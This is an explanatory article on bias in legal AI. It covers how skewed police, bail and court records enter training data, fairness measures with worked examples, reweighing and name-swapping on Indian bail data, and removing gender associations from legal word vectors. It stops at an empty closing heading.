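# Correcting bias in legal AI when the training record is skewed

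## How a legal model learns from past cases, and where it can be corrected

Legal AI is software that predicts, ranks, summarises or advises on legal matters. It includes the risk scores that some American courts consult before releasing a defendant, programs that forecast how a tribunal will rule, and large language models that draft and summarise legal documents. Developers build nearly all of it by collecting judgments, police reports, charges and sentences from past cases (together, the record) and fitting a model to the patterns in them. If police and courts treated one group differently from another, the patterns include that difference.

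A record is skewed when it differs from what people take it to measure, and the size or direction of the difference varies by group. For instance, people often use arrests to measure crime, but police may record crimes more fully in one neighbourhood than in another. A disparity is a difference between groups in a model's outputs or errors. It may come from a skewed record or from something else, and whether it is unjust is a separate question. Researchers have tried to remove disparities by changing the training data, the model, its input text or its outputs. How well these changes work depends on what was wrong with the record.

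### Documents in, outcomes as labels, prediction out

Most legal prediction relies on supervised learning. The developer assembles examples that each pair a description of a case with its outcome, called the label. An algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the descriptions with as few errors as possible, and the developer then tests the rule on cases withheld from training.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, did this for the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears workplace disputes over matters such as dismissal, pay and discrimination. They started from 13,253 written judgments containing 33,158 claims. The input for each claim was a short summary of the facts plus a phrase such as "discrimination due to age", and the label was win, loss or other. A language model extracted the labels for 32,030 training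 claims from the judgments, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. One of their models counted three-word phrases and gave each a weight; for example, "claimant failed to" pushed the prediction towards a loss.

That phrase reveals the outcome. Tribunals write their judgments after deciding, so the "facts" in them can already lean towards the result, and researchers can rarely get the papers that the parties filed beforehand. Watson and colleagues picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, 4% of the model's vocabulary, and trained a model on those alone. It scored 56 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones, compared with 62 for the model with the full vocabulary. Their list of phrases is rough (a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the sorting in 53% of them), and a model retrained without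 the 200 phrases still scored almost 62, so the summaries held other useful information. But the algorithm uses whatever predicts the label, whether that is a legal reason, a turn of phrase or a hint of the claimant's sex.

Developers train general-purpose language models to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and a user can then ask one how a claim will end without supplying any labelled cases. The record of past cases still enters the training text, because many judgments and much of the commentary on them are public.

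### One theft, from the street to the law reports

Suppose someone takes a bicycle from outside a shop in an American city, and half an hour later two officers stop a nineteen-year-old riding one like it. A case like this produces the kinds of documents that legal models learn from.

The officers were there because their department patrols that neighbourhood heavily. Another rider on a stolen bicycle in a quiet suburb meets no patrol and leaves no document. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that heavier policing of minority communities changes the relationship between crime and arrests, so equal numbers of arrests can reflect different amounts of crime. Heavier policing also finds more offences, which then seem to justify even more policing.

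A police report is generally the only written record of an encounter with police, and it can influence whether a prosecutor brings charges, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The officer writing it chooses whether to say that a young man "fled" or "rode off". *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that descriptions of the same crime can vary with the race and gender of the offender and victim, though nobody knows how common this is in police reports. One of the works it cites is about crime news. Some departments now have AI write the first draft of reports. In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers who corrected prewritten reports missed serious errors, including a claim that the suspect was holding a knife when he was not. The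 officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better.

Next a prosecutor decides whether to charge theft, something more serious, or nothing. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, model a criminal case as a chain of such decisions, each of which limits what can happen next. They used text-matching rules to extract 20 kinds of outcome from clerks' notes for 2,533 cases in one mid-sized US city. A refusal to charge is one of the outcomes that end a case. They deliberately sampled extra cases with rare outcomes, so their counts do not show how often prosecutors refuse. A refused case never produces a judgment, so it is missing from the data of any model trained on judgments. If prosecutors drop weak cases against one group more readily than against another, the remaining cases against the two groups are not comparable.

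Our prosecutor charges the young man with theft, and the judge sets bail at $1,000. Bail is release before trial on condition that the defendant returns to court, sometimes with money as security. The young man cannot pay, so he waits in jail. Guards bring him to his hearing, and the clerk notes that he appeared. A developer who wants to predict missed court dates will find that note and count him as reliable.

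*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear, compared with only 0.01% of those who were refused bail. Of those who had not paid their bail in full, 99.3% appeared. We don't know what the defendants in these two groups would have done if they had been released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

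Steging and Zbiegień compare five ways to handle the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. A developer can keep the clerk's entries as they stand, or assume that everyone in jail would have failed to appear. The developer can also leave out the jailed defendants, with or without giving extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble them, or copy each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants. Each option rests on an assumption that nobody can check against the data. Leaving people out also changes what the model estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model that learns only from observed outcomes estimates what happens to people whom a human decision-maker had already judged suitable. In bail cases, such a model estimates whether a defendant will return to court, given that a judge already expected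 them to.

Most criminal cases end in a plea deal, and the label "guilty" then records a bargain. A young man who pleads guilty after six weeks in jail, for example, may mainly have wanted to go home. If he had gone to trial and lost, there might be a written judgment with a statement of facts. Models that predict verdicts usually treat such statements as neutral, but *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that the statements often lean towards guilt and carry the prosecution's view of events into the model.

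Finally, suppose he appeals without a lawyer. The court will probably decide the appeal in an unpublished opinion, which is typically short and sets no precedent. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 400,000 US federal appeals. Between 2008 and 2018, only 2.1% of appeals brought without a lawyer led to a published opinion, and appellants with counsel were over twelve times as likely to get one. Courts published opinions in 17.4% of civil appeals overall, but in 5% of those involving prisoners and 37.9% of those in which the United States had been the plaintiff. Brown and colleagues do not claim that lacking a lawyer causes non-publication; weaker or more routine appeals could explain part of the gap. A bicycle theft would also normally go through the state courts, and federal figures are only a hint of what happens there. The general pattern has lasted,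 with 85.9% of federal appeals opinions and orders unpublished in the year to 30 September 2025, according to the federal judiciary's own statistics (U.S. Courts).

This matters because published opinions are the easiest legal text to obtain. Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* describes a free database of over nine million decisions that covers more than 99% of the precedential case law published in the United States. A developer who downloads those precedents still gets very few cases like this one.

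### Three faults that need different cures

People tend to call all of these distortions "biased data". Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase because it covers problems that need different fixes, which they illustrate with two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she narrows the gap by adding photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by the human assessors who introduced the difference, and more of their ratings repeat it.

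Legal data has a problem similar to the smile detector's when it includes too few cases from a group. Published appeals include hardly any appellants without lawyers, so a model trained on them is likely to make poor predictions for that group. Collecting more of their cases can fix this, and sometimes giving extra weight to the existing ones can too, but only if the labels on those cases are sound.

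Label bias is a different problem, in which the labels for a group are wrong. If the label is "rearrested" and the developer treats it as "committed another crime", people in heavily policed areas will have too many positive labels. Adding more cases doesn't fix this, because it adds more wrong labels too. A better measure of the crime itself would help, as would outside knowledge of how large the error is in each group.

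A label can be correct even when the decision it records was unjust. Suppose a judge set a young man's bail higher because of his race, and the court file records the amount accurately. A model that accurately predicts bail from such files will predict a high amount for the next defendant like him. Comparing the model's predictions with the record won't expose the bias, because the two agree. Somebody has to decide what the model should predict instead of what judges did.

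The same entry can have more than one of these faults, depending on how it is used. "Bail denied" correctly records what a judge did, but it is a poor label for who would have missed court. People also disagree about what a gap between groups means. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two starting assumptions. One is that the data accurately reflect real differences between people. The other is that the groups are fundamentally equal, so a gap in the data points to bad measurement or past injustice. Counting more cases will not settle which assumption is right.

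### Four ways to measure a disparity

To compare groups, write A for a person's group, Y for the recorded outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction and R for the score behind the prediction. P is a proportion, and the upright bar means "among those with". For two groups a and b, the usual measures are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b). Equal shares of each group receive the positive prediction.
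- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=b). The true positive rates are equal.
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b) for both y=1 and y=0. The false positive rates have to match as well.
- Calibration: P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 | R=r, A=b) for every score r. Among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in both groups.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard definition of equalised odds. Some writers use a stricter form of calibration, which also requires, for example, that 70% of the people who received a score of 0.7 had the outcome.

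Here are invented counts for a model that predicts whether defendants will appear in court. All 200 defendants were free before trial, so every outcome is known.

| What happened | Model's prediction | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | Will appear | 60 | 45 |
| Appeared | Will not appear | 20 | 15 |
| Failed to appear | Will appear | 5 | 20 |
| Failed to appear | Will not appear | 15 | 20 |
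| Total | | 100 | 100 |

The model satisfies demographic parity because it predicted that 65 people in each group would appear. It also satisfies equal opportunity because it correctly predicted 75% of the appearances in each group (60 of 80 in group a and 45 of 60 in group b). It fails equalised odds because, among those who stayed away, it wrongly predicted that 5 of 20 people (25%) in group a and 20 of 40 (50%) in group b would appear. If we treat the two predictions as a score with two values, it also fails calibration, since 60 of the 65 people predicted to appear in group a did so (92%), compared with 45 of 65 in group b (69%). No model can pass all four tests when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, as it is here.

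Three of the four measures take Y from the record, so errors in the record can distort them. If 10 of the 20 people in group b who "failed to appear" after a favourable prediction had come to court but the clerk missed them, the true false positive rate for group b would be 10 of 30, or 33%, and the gap between the groups would fall from 25 percentage points to 8. Equal opportunity, which seemed to hold exactly, would be slightly off (55 of 70, or 79%, for group b against 75% for group a). An auditor could not detect the error from the table. *Classification*, a chapter in an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes the related argument that equal error rates do no good when the target is inadequate because it reflects existing injustice, and that sometimes the right course is to stop using the model.

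### Five places to make a correction

*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) sorts the technical remedies by whether they act before, during or after training. In legal work, someone can also edit the document that a finished model or a human reader receives, or go back to the record.

1. The data. Developers can add, remove or reweight training cases so that groups or outcomes are better balanced. Researchers have tried this with bail decisions from India.

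2. The training of the model. Group-robust training gives extra weight to the groups on which a model does worst, or penalises differences between groups. The main test used decisions from four courts. One is the European Court of Human Rights, whose cases, as *HALF* (2025) describes them, come with the violated articles as labels and with the applicant's age and gender and the defendant state as group markers. Attempts to strip gender associations out of legal language models belong here as well, since they alter the model itself.

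3. The input text. In California, prosecutors have made charging decisions on police narratives with the signs of race taken out. Deleting the word for a person's race is not enough, because other details act as proxies, features that reveal a trait without naming it. *Classification* explains how many weak hints add up to a good guess, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) notes that models pick up such hints from the language of legal documents. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of race-blind charging, includes instructions for a language model to guess the accused person's race from descriptions of features such as the nose or jawline.

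4. The output. A court or developer can leave the model alone and change what happens to its answers. For criminal risk scores this means moving the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk, perhaps to a different place for each group. For general-purpose language models it means an output filter that blocks or rewrites answers, which developers often combine with instructions in the prompt. These methods work even on a model that nobody outside the company can retrain.

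5. The record itself. Police, clerks and courts can change what they write down, or researchers can look for a second measure of the same thing and estimate how far the first is off. The case to study is the arrest record, which risk scores use both as a person's criminal history and, in the form of rearrest, as the outcome to predict. An error in recording arrests can therefore enter such a model twice.

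## Rebalancing the training data: bail decisions in India

Training data is the earliest point at which a developer can correct a model, and changing it requires no new algorithm. Computer scientists have measured a gap between Hindu and Muslim names in a model trained on bail decisions from northern India, and economists have separately studied whether Indian judges favour defendants of their own religion.

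### The Hindi Legal Documents Corpus

Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) collected 912,568 documents for *HLDC* from the district courts of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The cases date from May 2019 to May 2021, and nearly a third of the documents are bail applications. India's district courts had about 40 million cases pending in late 2021, half of them in courts that work in Hindi. The team hoped a program could give judges a first analysis of each bail application.

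Their software successfully split 176,849 bail documents into the facts and arguments, the judge's summary and the result. The task is to predict from the facts and arguments whether the judge granted bail. Judges granted it in 62% of these cases, so always predicting "granted" would be right 62% of the time. The best models reached 82% when the training and test cases came from the same districts, and 78% on districts that were absent from training, where local dialect made the text harder to interpret. Some errors look unavoidable. For example, two drug possession cases involved only slightly different quantities but had opposite outcomes.

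Kapoor and colleagues also tried to remove identity from the text. They used lists of Indian names to replace people's names with a placeholder, and removed judges' names because outcomes correlate with them. Some names evidently remained, because the next team based its study on them.

### Swapping a Hindu name for a Muslim one

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, drew 10,000 cases at random from the corpus and reduced each to seven features. Five were keywords from an algorithm that sorts documents into topics, and two were types of crime, such as theft or dowry (demands for payment from a bride's family, which sometimes end in her death). To predict the bail decision, they then trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple tests on the features.

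Next they ran a counterfactual test. They took cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords, replaced it with a name from the other community without changing anything else, and recorded how far the predicted probability of refusal moved. The overall gap was 0.237, or about 24 percentage points. It was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry, but only 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs.

It is less clear which group the model favoured. In eleven murder cases where the model had predicted refusal, Hindu names switched the answer to "granted" 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. Girhepuje and colleagues read this as bias towards Hindus. In three dowry cases where the model had predicted bail, Hindu names switched the answer to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which they read as bias against Hindus. But Hindu names caused more switches in both directions. The same pattern would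 appear if the team had tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones, and the paper does not give the number of each.

The labels are also puzzling. Only 36% of the sampled cases ended in bail, compared with 62% in the full bail corpus, a difference too large to be due to chance in a random sample of 10,000. Girhepuje and colleagues do not explain it. The 36% is close to the 38% of cases in the full corpus that did not end in bail. If the "granted" and "refused" labels had been swapped, each gap would be the same size but in the opposite direction.

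The size of the gap may not carry over to other models. In a tree with only seven features, one keyword can matter a great deal, and the keywords describe a topic more than an applicant. One case in the paper has "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "animals" and "recovered" among its keywords, so the name may mainly indicate the type of case. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect religion with bail from these documents. Girhepuje and colleagues say that it does not show bias in the courts, and suggest that the larger number of Hindu cases may have skewed the model. They did not try to remove the gap. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (2024) improved prediction accuracy on the same corpus.

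### Reweighing, and adding copies with the names swapped

How could a developer remove such a gap before training? Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe several methods that work on any table of past decisions. One deletes the group marker and the features most closely related to it. Others change some of the labels, or duplicate some cases and drop others. Reweighing keeps every case and every label, but makes some cases count for more in training. Each case gets the weight

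P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. (Group-robust training also changes weights, but it bases them on the model's errors.)

Suppose judges granted bail to 60 of 100 applicants in group a and 40 of 100 in group b. Half of the applicants belong to group a and half of all applications succeeded, so if bail didn't depend on group, we would expect successful applications from group a to make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the data. They make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. Successful applications from group b make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Refusals get a weight of 1.25 in group a and 0.83 in group b. After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 50 grants and 50 refusals.

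Counterfactual augmentation works on the text instead. The developer adds a copy of each case with the identity words swapped and the label unchanged. If a judge refused bail to Salim, the developer adds a copy in which Kishore is refused bail on the same facts. Names then no longer help to predict the outcome, so training does not push the model to rely on them.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose each of the applicants above is accused of either theft or robbery, and judges treat the groups alike, granting bail in 80% of theft cases and 30% of robbery cases. Group a has 60 theft cases and 40 robbery cases, while group b has 20 and 80, which gives the same 60 and 40 grants as before. The table shows the chance of bail a model would predict if it learned the rates in its training data exactly. The last two columns are averages over the original applicants.

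| Training data | Theft, a | Theft, b | Robbery, a | Robbery, b | All of a | All of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Reweighed, model uses group and charge | 73% | 86% | 22% | 39% | 53% | 48% |
| Reweighed, model uses charge only | 77% | 77% | 33% | 33% | 59% | 42% |
| Copies with swapped names added | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Reweighing closes most of the gap if the model can use the person's group, but people facing the same charge then get different predictions depending on their group. If the model can use only the charge, reweighing has very little effect. Adding the swapped copies changes nothing, because judges in this example never reacted to the name. A model trained with those copies would pass the counterfactual test perfectly and still predict bail for far fewer people in group b.

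Whether that is a failure depends on where the charges came from. People in group b may have committed more robberies, or police may have written "robbery" for group b where they would have written "theft" for group a. In the second case, judges who treated equal charges equally passed on the police's unequal treatment, and swapping names preserves it. The same goes for criminal history that already differs by group. Reweighing would at least correct in the right direction here, but it assumes that grant rates should be equal, and it bases the size of the correction on the gap in grants, which may not match the error in the charges.

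Swapped copies do help when judges react to the name itself. If judges had granted bail in 80% of theft cases in group a and 60% in group b, the copies would lead the model to predict a 75% chance of bail for everyone accused of theft. That is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of cases, so the predicted chance rises 15 points for group b and falls 5 points for group a.

The developer also has to find all the identity words, and even then a disparity can persist through proxies, which Kamiran and Calders call the redlining effect. For example, a developer can change "Mohammad" to "Kishore" in the cow slaughter case, but the charge may well still hint at religion. *Islamophobia in the Justice System and Judicial Mitigation in Bihar, India* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists state cow-protection laws among the policies that have left Muslims vulnerable. The developer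 can't replace the charge too without turning the case into a different one.

### Fine-tuning on invented cases

In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) came close to testing counterfactual augmentation on language models, but they used invented cases instead of court decisions. They wrote about 100 short situations, combined them with 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code, and asked language models whether the section applied. Each prompt also gave the person a name and an identity, drawn from 32 regions, seven castes, six religions or two genders. In one, a Marathi man called Prabodh has planted a tree in a garden, and the model has to say whether the law on murder applies. The correct answer was "yes" for only 7% of the roughly 74,000 prompts.

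Their safety score combines consistency with correctness. Prompts that differ only in identity form a set, such as the 32 versions of the tree-planting prompt that vary the region. The relative fairness score (RFS) is the share of sets in which the model gives the same answer every time. For correctness they use F1, which balances wrong "yes" answers against missed ones and is zero for a model that never says "yes". The two go into a weighted harmonic mean, the Legal Safety Score (LSS):

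LSS = (1 + β²) × RFS × F1 / (RFS + β² × F1)

Values of β above 1 put more weight on fairness. Tripathi and colleagues mostly set β to 1, so a model with an RFS of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.6 has a safety score of 0.72. Because the score is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either part is low. For example, before fine-tuning, Meta's LLaMA-2 answered "no" to almost everything, which made it very consistent across identities and correct about 93% of the time, but its safety score was close to zero.

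The fairness part requires every answer in a set to agree, so larger sets are harder to pass. An unbiased model that gives a stray answer at random 1% of the time would pass 98% of the gender sets, which have two prompts each, but only 72% of the region sets, which have 32. A lower score for region than for gender therefore doesn't necessarily mean more regional bias.

Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, on two versions of the data. One version kept people's identities, and the other replaced them with X. They took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Both versions raised the safety score, and they worked about equally well.

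So the models did not need to see the same case under many identities. Most likely, they learned the task, and because the correct answer never depended on who the person was, a model that answered correctly was also consistent across identities. This works because the researchers wrote the labels themselves. If the labels were real bail decisions, a more accurate model could also reproduce any disparity in them more closely.

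These models date from 2023, but later models have also shown bias against Indian groups. In tests outside law, *FairI Tales* (2025) found that language models were consistently negative about marginalised castes such as Dalits, and about people from regions such as Bihar. Bias can also enter through images. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) studies bail predictions by models that accept both images and text, using Indian case documents paired with photographs of faces from the Illinois prison system.

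### How much of a gap comes from the judges

A developer choosing between these corrections would want to know whether judges react to a defendant's religion. The largest study of this question, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), used records of more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The records did not give anyone's religion, so the team trained a classifier to infer it from names, with about 97% accuracy.

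Court rules in India assign cases to judges in a way that neither side can easily influence. This let the team compare defendants of the same religion who faced the same charge, in the same court and month, but came before judges of different religions. Having a Muslim judge instead of a non-Muslim one did not help Muslim defendants more than it helped other defendants. The estimated in-group effect on acquittals was never above 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out an effect as large as 0.6 points with 95% confidence. Studies with similar designs in other countries have usually found effects of 5 to 20 points. The team found a hint of religious favouritism during Ramadan, of about 2 points, but it was only marginally significant. The journal version, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025), reports effects close to zero for religion, and some favouritism when judge and defendant share a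 rare surname.

This is good evidence against in-group bias, but the design cannot detect a bias that all judges share. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges both acquitted 15% of Muslim defendants and 20% of everyone else, the in-group effect would be zero. Ash and colleagues also dropped bail decisions from their sample, so their result does not directly apply to the decisions in the Hindi corpus.

Average bias can also be zero when individual judges are biased in opposite directions. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, used the same data to estimate the in-group bias of individual judges. Within a single court, moving from a judge at the 25th percentile of bias to one at the 75th raised the relative chance of acquittal for a defendant of the judge's own religion by 7.5 percentage points. This is a large difference for an individual defendant, since the average acquittal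 rate is only about 17%. A model trained on all the judges' decisions would learn something close to their average and might show hardly any gap.

Yoresh and Zou cite a 2023 study by Bharti and Roy of bail decisions in Uttar Pradesh. It found that judges who had lived through Hindu-Muslim riots in early childhood were stricter about bail. Bhupatiraju and colleagues add that these judges were especially strict when the defendant was Muslim. Some of the gap in bail data could therefore come from judges.

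But much of it could arise before a judge is involved. Ash and colleagues found that Muslims, relative to their share of the population, were 37% more likely to face a robbery charge and 5% less likely to face a murder charge. They could not tell from their data whether these gaps came from differences in conduct or in policing. Lawyers may matter too. In the High Court of Bihar, a neighbouring state, Bhupatiraju and colleagues found that Muslim petitioners were about 30 percentage points more likely than others to have a Muslim lawyer, and that cases with both a Muslim petitioner and a Muslim lawyer succeeded 7 percentage points less often than other cases. Either pattern could create a gap between religious groups in the training data even if every judge ignored religion.

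Newer data could help show where religious disparities in bail decisions arise. *IBPS* (2025) provides data on more than 150,000 bail cases from India's High Courts, with separate fields for the statutes involved, the applicant's past criminal record and the time spent in custody. If researchers inferred religion from names, as Ash and colleagues did, they could compare bail outcomes for Hindu and Muslim applicants with the same charges and history. A remaining gap would suggest that the disparity arises at the bail hearing or from something the fields leave out. If the gap disappeared, police might still have arrested or charged the two groups differently.

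## Removing gender associations from legal language models

A developer can also change how the model represents words, without changing the training cases. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, including which words are associated with men or with women. Several researchers have tried to remove these gender associations from models built for legal text. They hope that if a model no longer connects "burglary" with men, it will handle cases about men and women more evenly. The removal works perfectly by the simplest measure, but the associations still show up on other measures, and nobody has yet shown that removing them makes legal predictions more even.

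### How a model stores an association

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. A program such as Word2Vec starts with random numbers and adjusts them until each word's vector helps predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "burglary" and "theft", end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

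An association test compares these similarities. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It uses two sets of reference words, A and B, and gives any other word w the score

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If A contains male words and B female ones, a positive score for "burglary" means its vector is closer to the male words. The same test picks up racial and gender stereotypes as well as harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. A simpler method subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a gender direction, then scores each word by its cosine with that direction. Words that lean male have negative scores.

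Models of the BERT type compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so "charge" has different numbers in "a criminal charge" and "a charge on the property". Since there is no single vector to score, researchers use template sentences instead. BERT learns by predicting hidden words. A researcher can therefore hide the first word of "he committed burglary" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "he" and "she". "He" may be more likely in any sentence, so a common score compares its probability with what it would be if the crime were hidden too:

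association = log [ P("he", crime shown) / P("he", crime hidden) ]

Suppose the word "burglary" raises a model's probability of "he" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.25 to 0.20. Each pronoun's score is the natural log of its new probability divided by its old one, which gives 0.18 for "he" and −0.22 for "she". The difference of about 0.4 measures how far "burglary" shifts the model towards "he" over "she".

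### Deleting the gender direction from legal word vectors

Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) applied the simpler method to legal text in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*. They started with Law2Vec, a public set of word vectors trained on 123,066 documents, mostly British and European legislation but also some US Supreme Court decisions. They also trained their own vectors on 327,248 documents from the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan, leaving out the Supreme Court decisions. They then scored 57 words connected with crime.

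In Law2Vec, every crime word except "complication" leaned male. "Burglary" scored −0.23 and "criminal" −0.22, and the scores averaged 0.11 in absolute value. In the team's own vectors, some crime words leaned male, such as "felony" at −0.12, and others leaned female, such as "assault" at 0.12. Sevim and colleagues think the Supreme Court decisions in Law2Vec's training data probably explain the difference, because the decisions describe real crimes and so reflect how often men and women commit them. They did not test this by adding the decisions to their own corpus. If they are right, the association in Law2Vec is partly an accurate summary of the cases, and removing it is less obviously right.

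The gender leanings in the team's own vectors may be largely due to chance. If 57 vectors of 300 numbers pointed in random directions, the most extreme scores would be roughly −0.13 and 0.13. The actual scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.16. The comparison is rough because real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, but it makes it hard to accept the team's conclusion that British and Australian legislation links crime with women while Canadian and EU legislation links it with men.

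To remove the associations, they used a method called hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had published in 2016. It has three steps.

1. Find the gender direction. The program takes ten pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the single direction b that accounts for most of the differences. In every set of legal vectors, this direction accounted for more than 60% of the variance.
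2. Neutralise. For every word that has no gender in its meaning, the program subtracts the part of the vector that lies along b and rescales the rest to length 1. In symbols, w′ = (w − (w·b)b) / ‖w − (w·b)b‖. Take an invented vector of two numbers, (−0.6, 0.8), where the first number is the gender part. Subtraction gives (0, 0.8) and rescaling gives (0, 1).
3. Equalise. The program adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" until they differ only along b. Every neutral word is then equally close to both.

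Afterwards, the scores of the crime words were all below one ten-millionth. This result was guaranteed, because step 2 removes b from the crime words and step 3 makes "he" and "she" differ only along b, so only rounding error remains. The method failed on the English translations of the Japanese laws because that small corpus lacked most of the word pairs the method needs.

Sevim and colleagues also checked whether the altered vectors were still useful. They averaged the vectors of all the words in a case file and trained a classifier to predict from the average whether the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had found a violation. The classifier worked about as well with the altered vectors as with the originals. For eight of the nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that they tested, accuracy rose or fell by about 3 percentage points at most. It fell by 7 points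 on the ninth, Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, but that article had only 44 test cases, so the drop amounts to three cases. The team did not compare the classifier's errors for male and female applicants, so the experiment doesn't show whether its predictions became more even.

The team came closest to that question with a counterfactual test on very short texts, not court decisions. They took 8,640 template sentences about men and women with various feelings and trained a model to rate the strength of the emotion from 0 to 1. The gaps between male and female sentences were small before debiasing, at most 0.03. They disappeared in Law2Vec after debiasing, but in the team's own combined vectors the gap for fear grew from 0.01 to 0.03.

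### What remains after the deletion

In their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg argued that this kind of debiasing hides gender associations without removing them, because the associations also exist in the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" may be equally close to "he" and "she" after the deletion, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one direction from a vector of 300 numbers leaves 299 others in which that pattern can survive.

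Sevim and colleagues ran Gonen and Goldberg's test on the legal vectors. From each set they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering program then sorted the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. If the deletion removed the pattern, the groups should match the original male and female lists about half the time.

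| Word vectors | Match before deletion | Match after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Law2Vec | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Team's own, all sources | 100% | 99.8% |
| UK | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| EU | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Canada | 100% | 100% |
| Australia | 99.9% | 97.1% |

A second test, based on each word's nearest neighbours, had a similar result. Debiasing made some difference for the Australian and EU vectors and almost none for the British and Canadian ones.

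The clustering result may overstate how much of this pattern is about gender. Words at opposite ends of almost any direction could also differ in subject matter, such as family law at one end and engineering standards at the other, and a clustering program would separate them by subject. The team did not repeat the test with a direction unrelated to gender, which would have shown how well words cluster without a gender difference.

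Still, Gonen and Goldberg's objection matters more for a legal classifier than for the vectors themselves. If past decisions treated men and women differently, a classifier trained on those decisions can still learn the difference from the directions that remain after the deletion. This is the redlining effect again, with the remaining directions as the proxy for gender.

### Fine-tuning BERT-type models

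Subtracting one direction is difficult in a model that computes a new vector for each word in each sentence. An alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues to train a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) fine-tuned BERT to predict hidden words in gender-neutral text, and its gender bias then fell on template sentences about occupations. Sevim and colleagues cited this work and suggested building similar templates from their crime words.

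Researchers at UMRAM, the same centre in Ankara, went on to do this in *Measuring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Legal Contextualized Language Models*, which they describe as the first study of its kind for legal models. They measured gender bias with template sentences about crimes and tried to reduce it by fine-tuning legal models on text from the Strasbourg court. They then used LexGLUE, a standard collection of legal language tasks, to check that the models still worked.

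Neither kind of test shows whether the fine-tuning helps the people in the cases. A better template score means that a word like "burglary" has less effect on whether the model predicts "he" or "she". LexGLUE measures how accurately a model classifies legal documents, and a model can keep its overall accuracy while its errors remain just as unequal between men and women. To find out whether the fine-tuning helps, researchers have to measure gender disparities in the model's legal predictions directly.

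### Do weaker associations make predictions more even?

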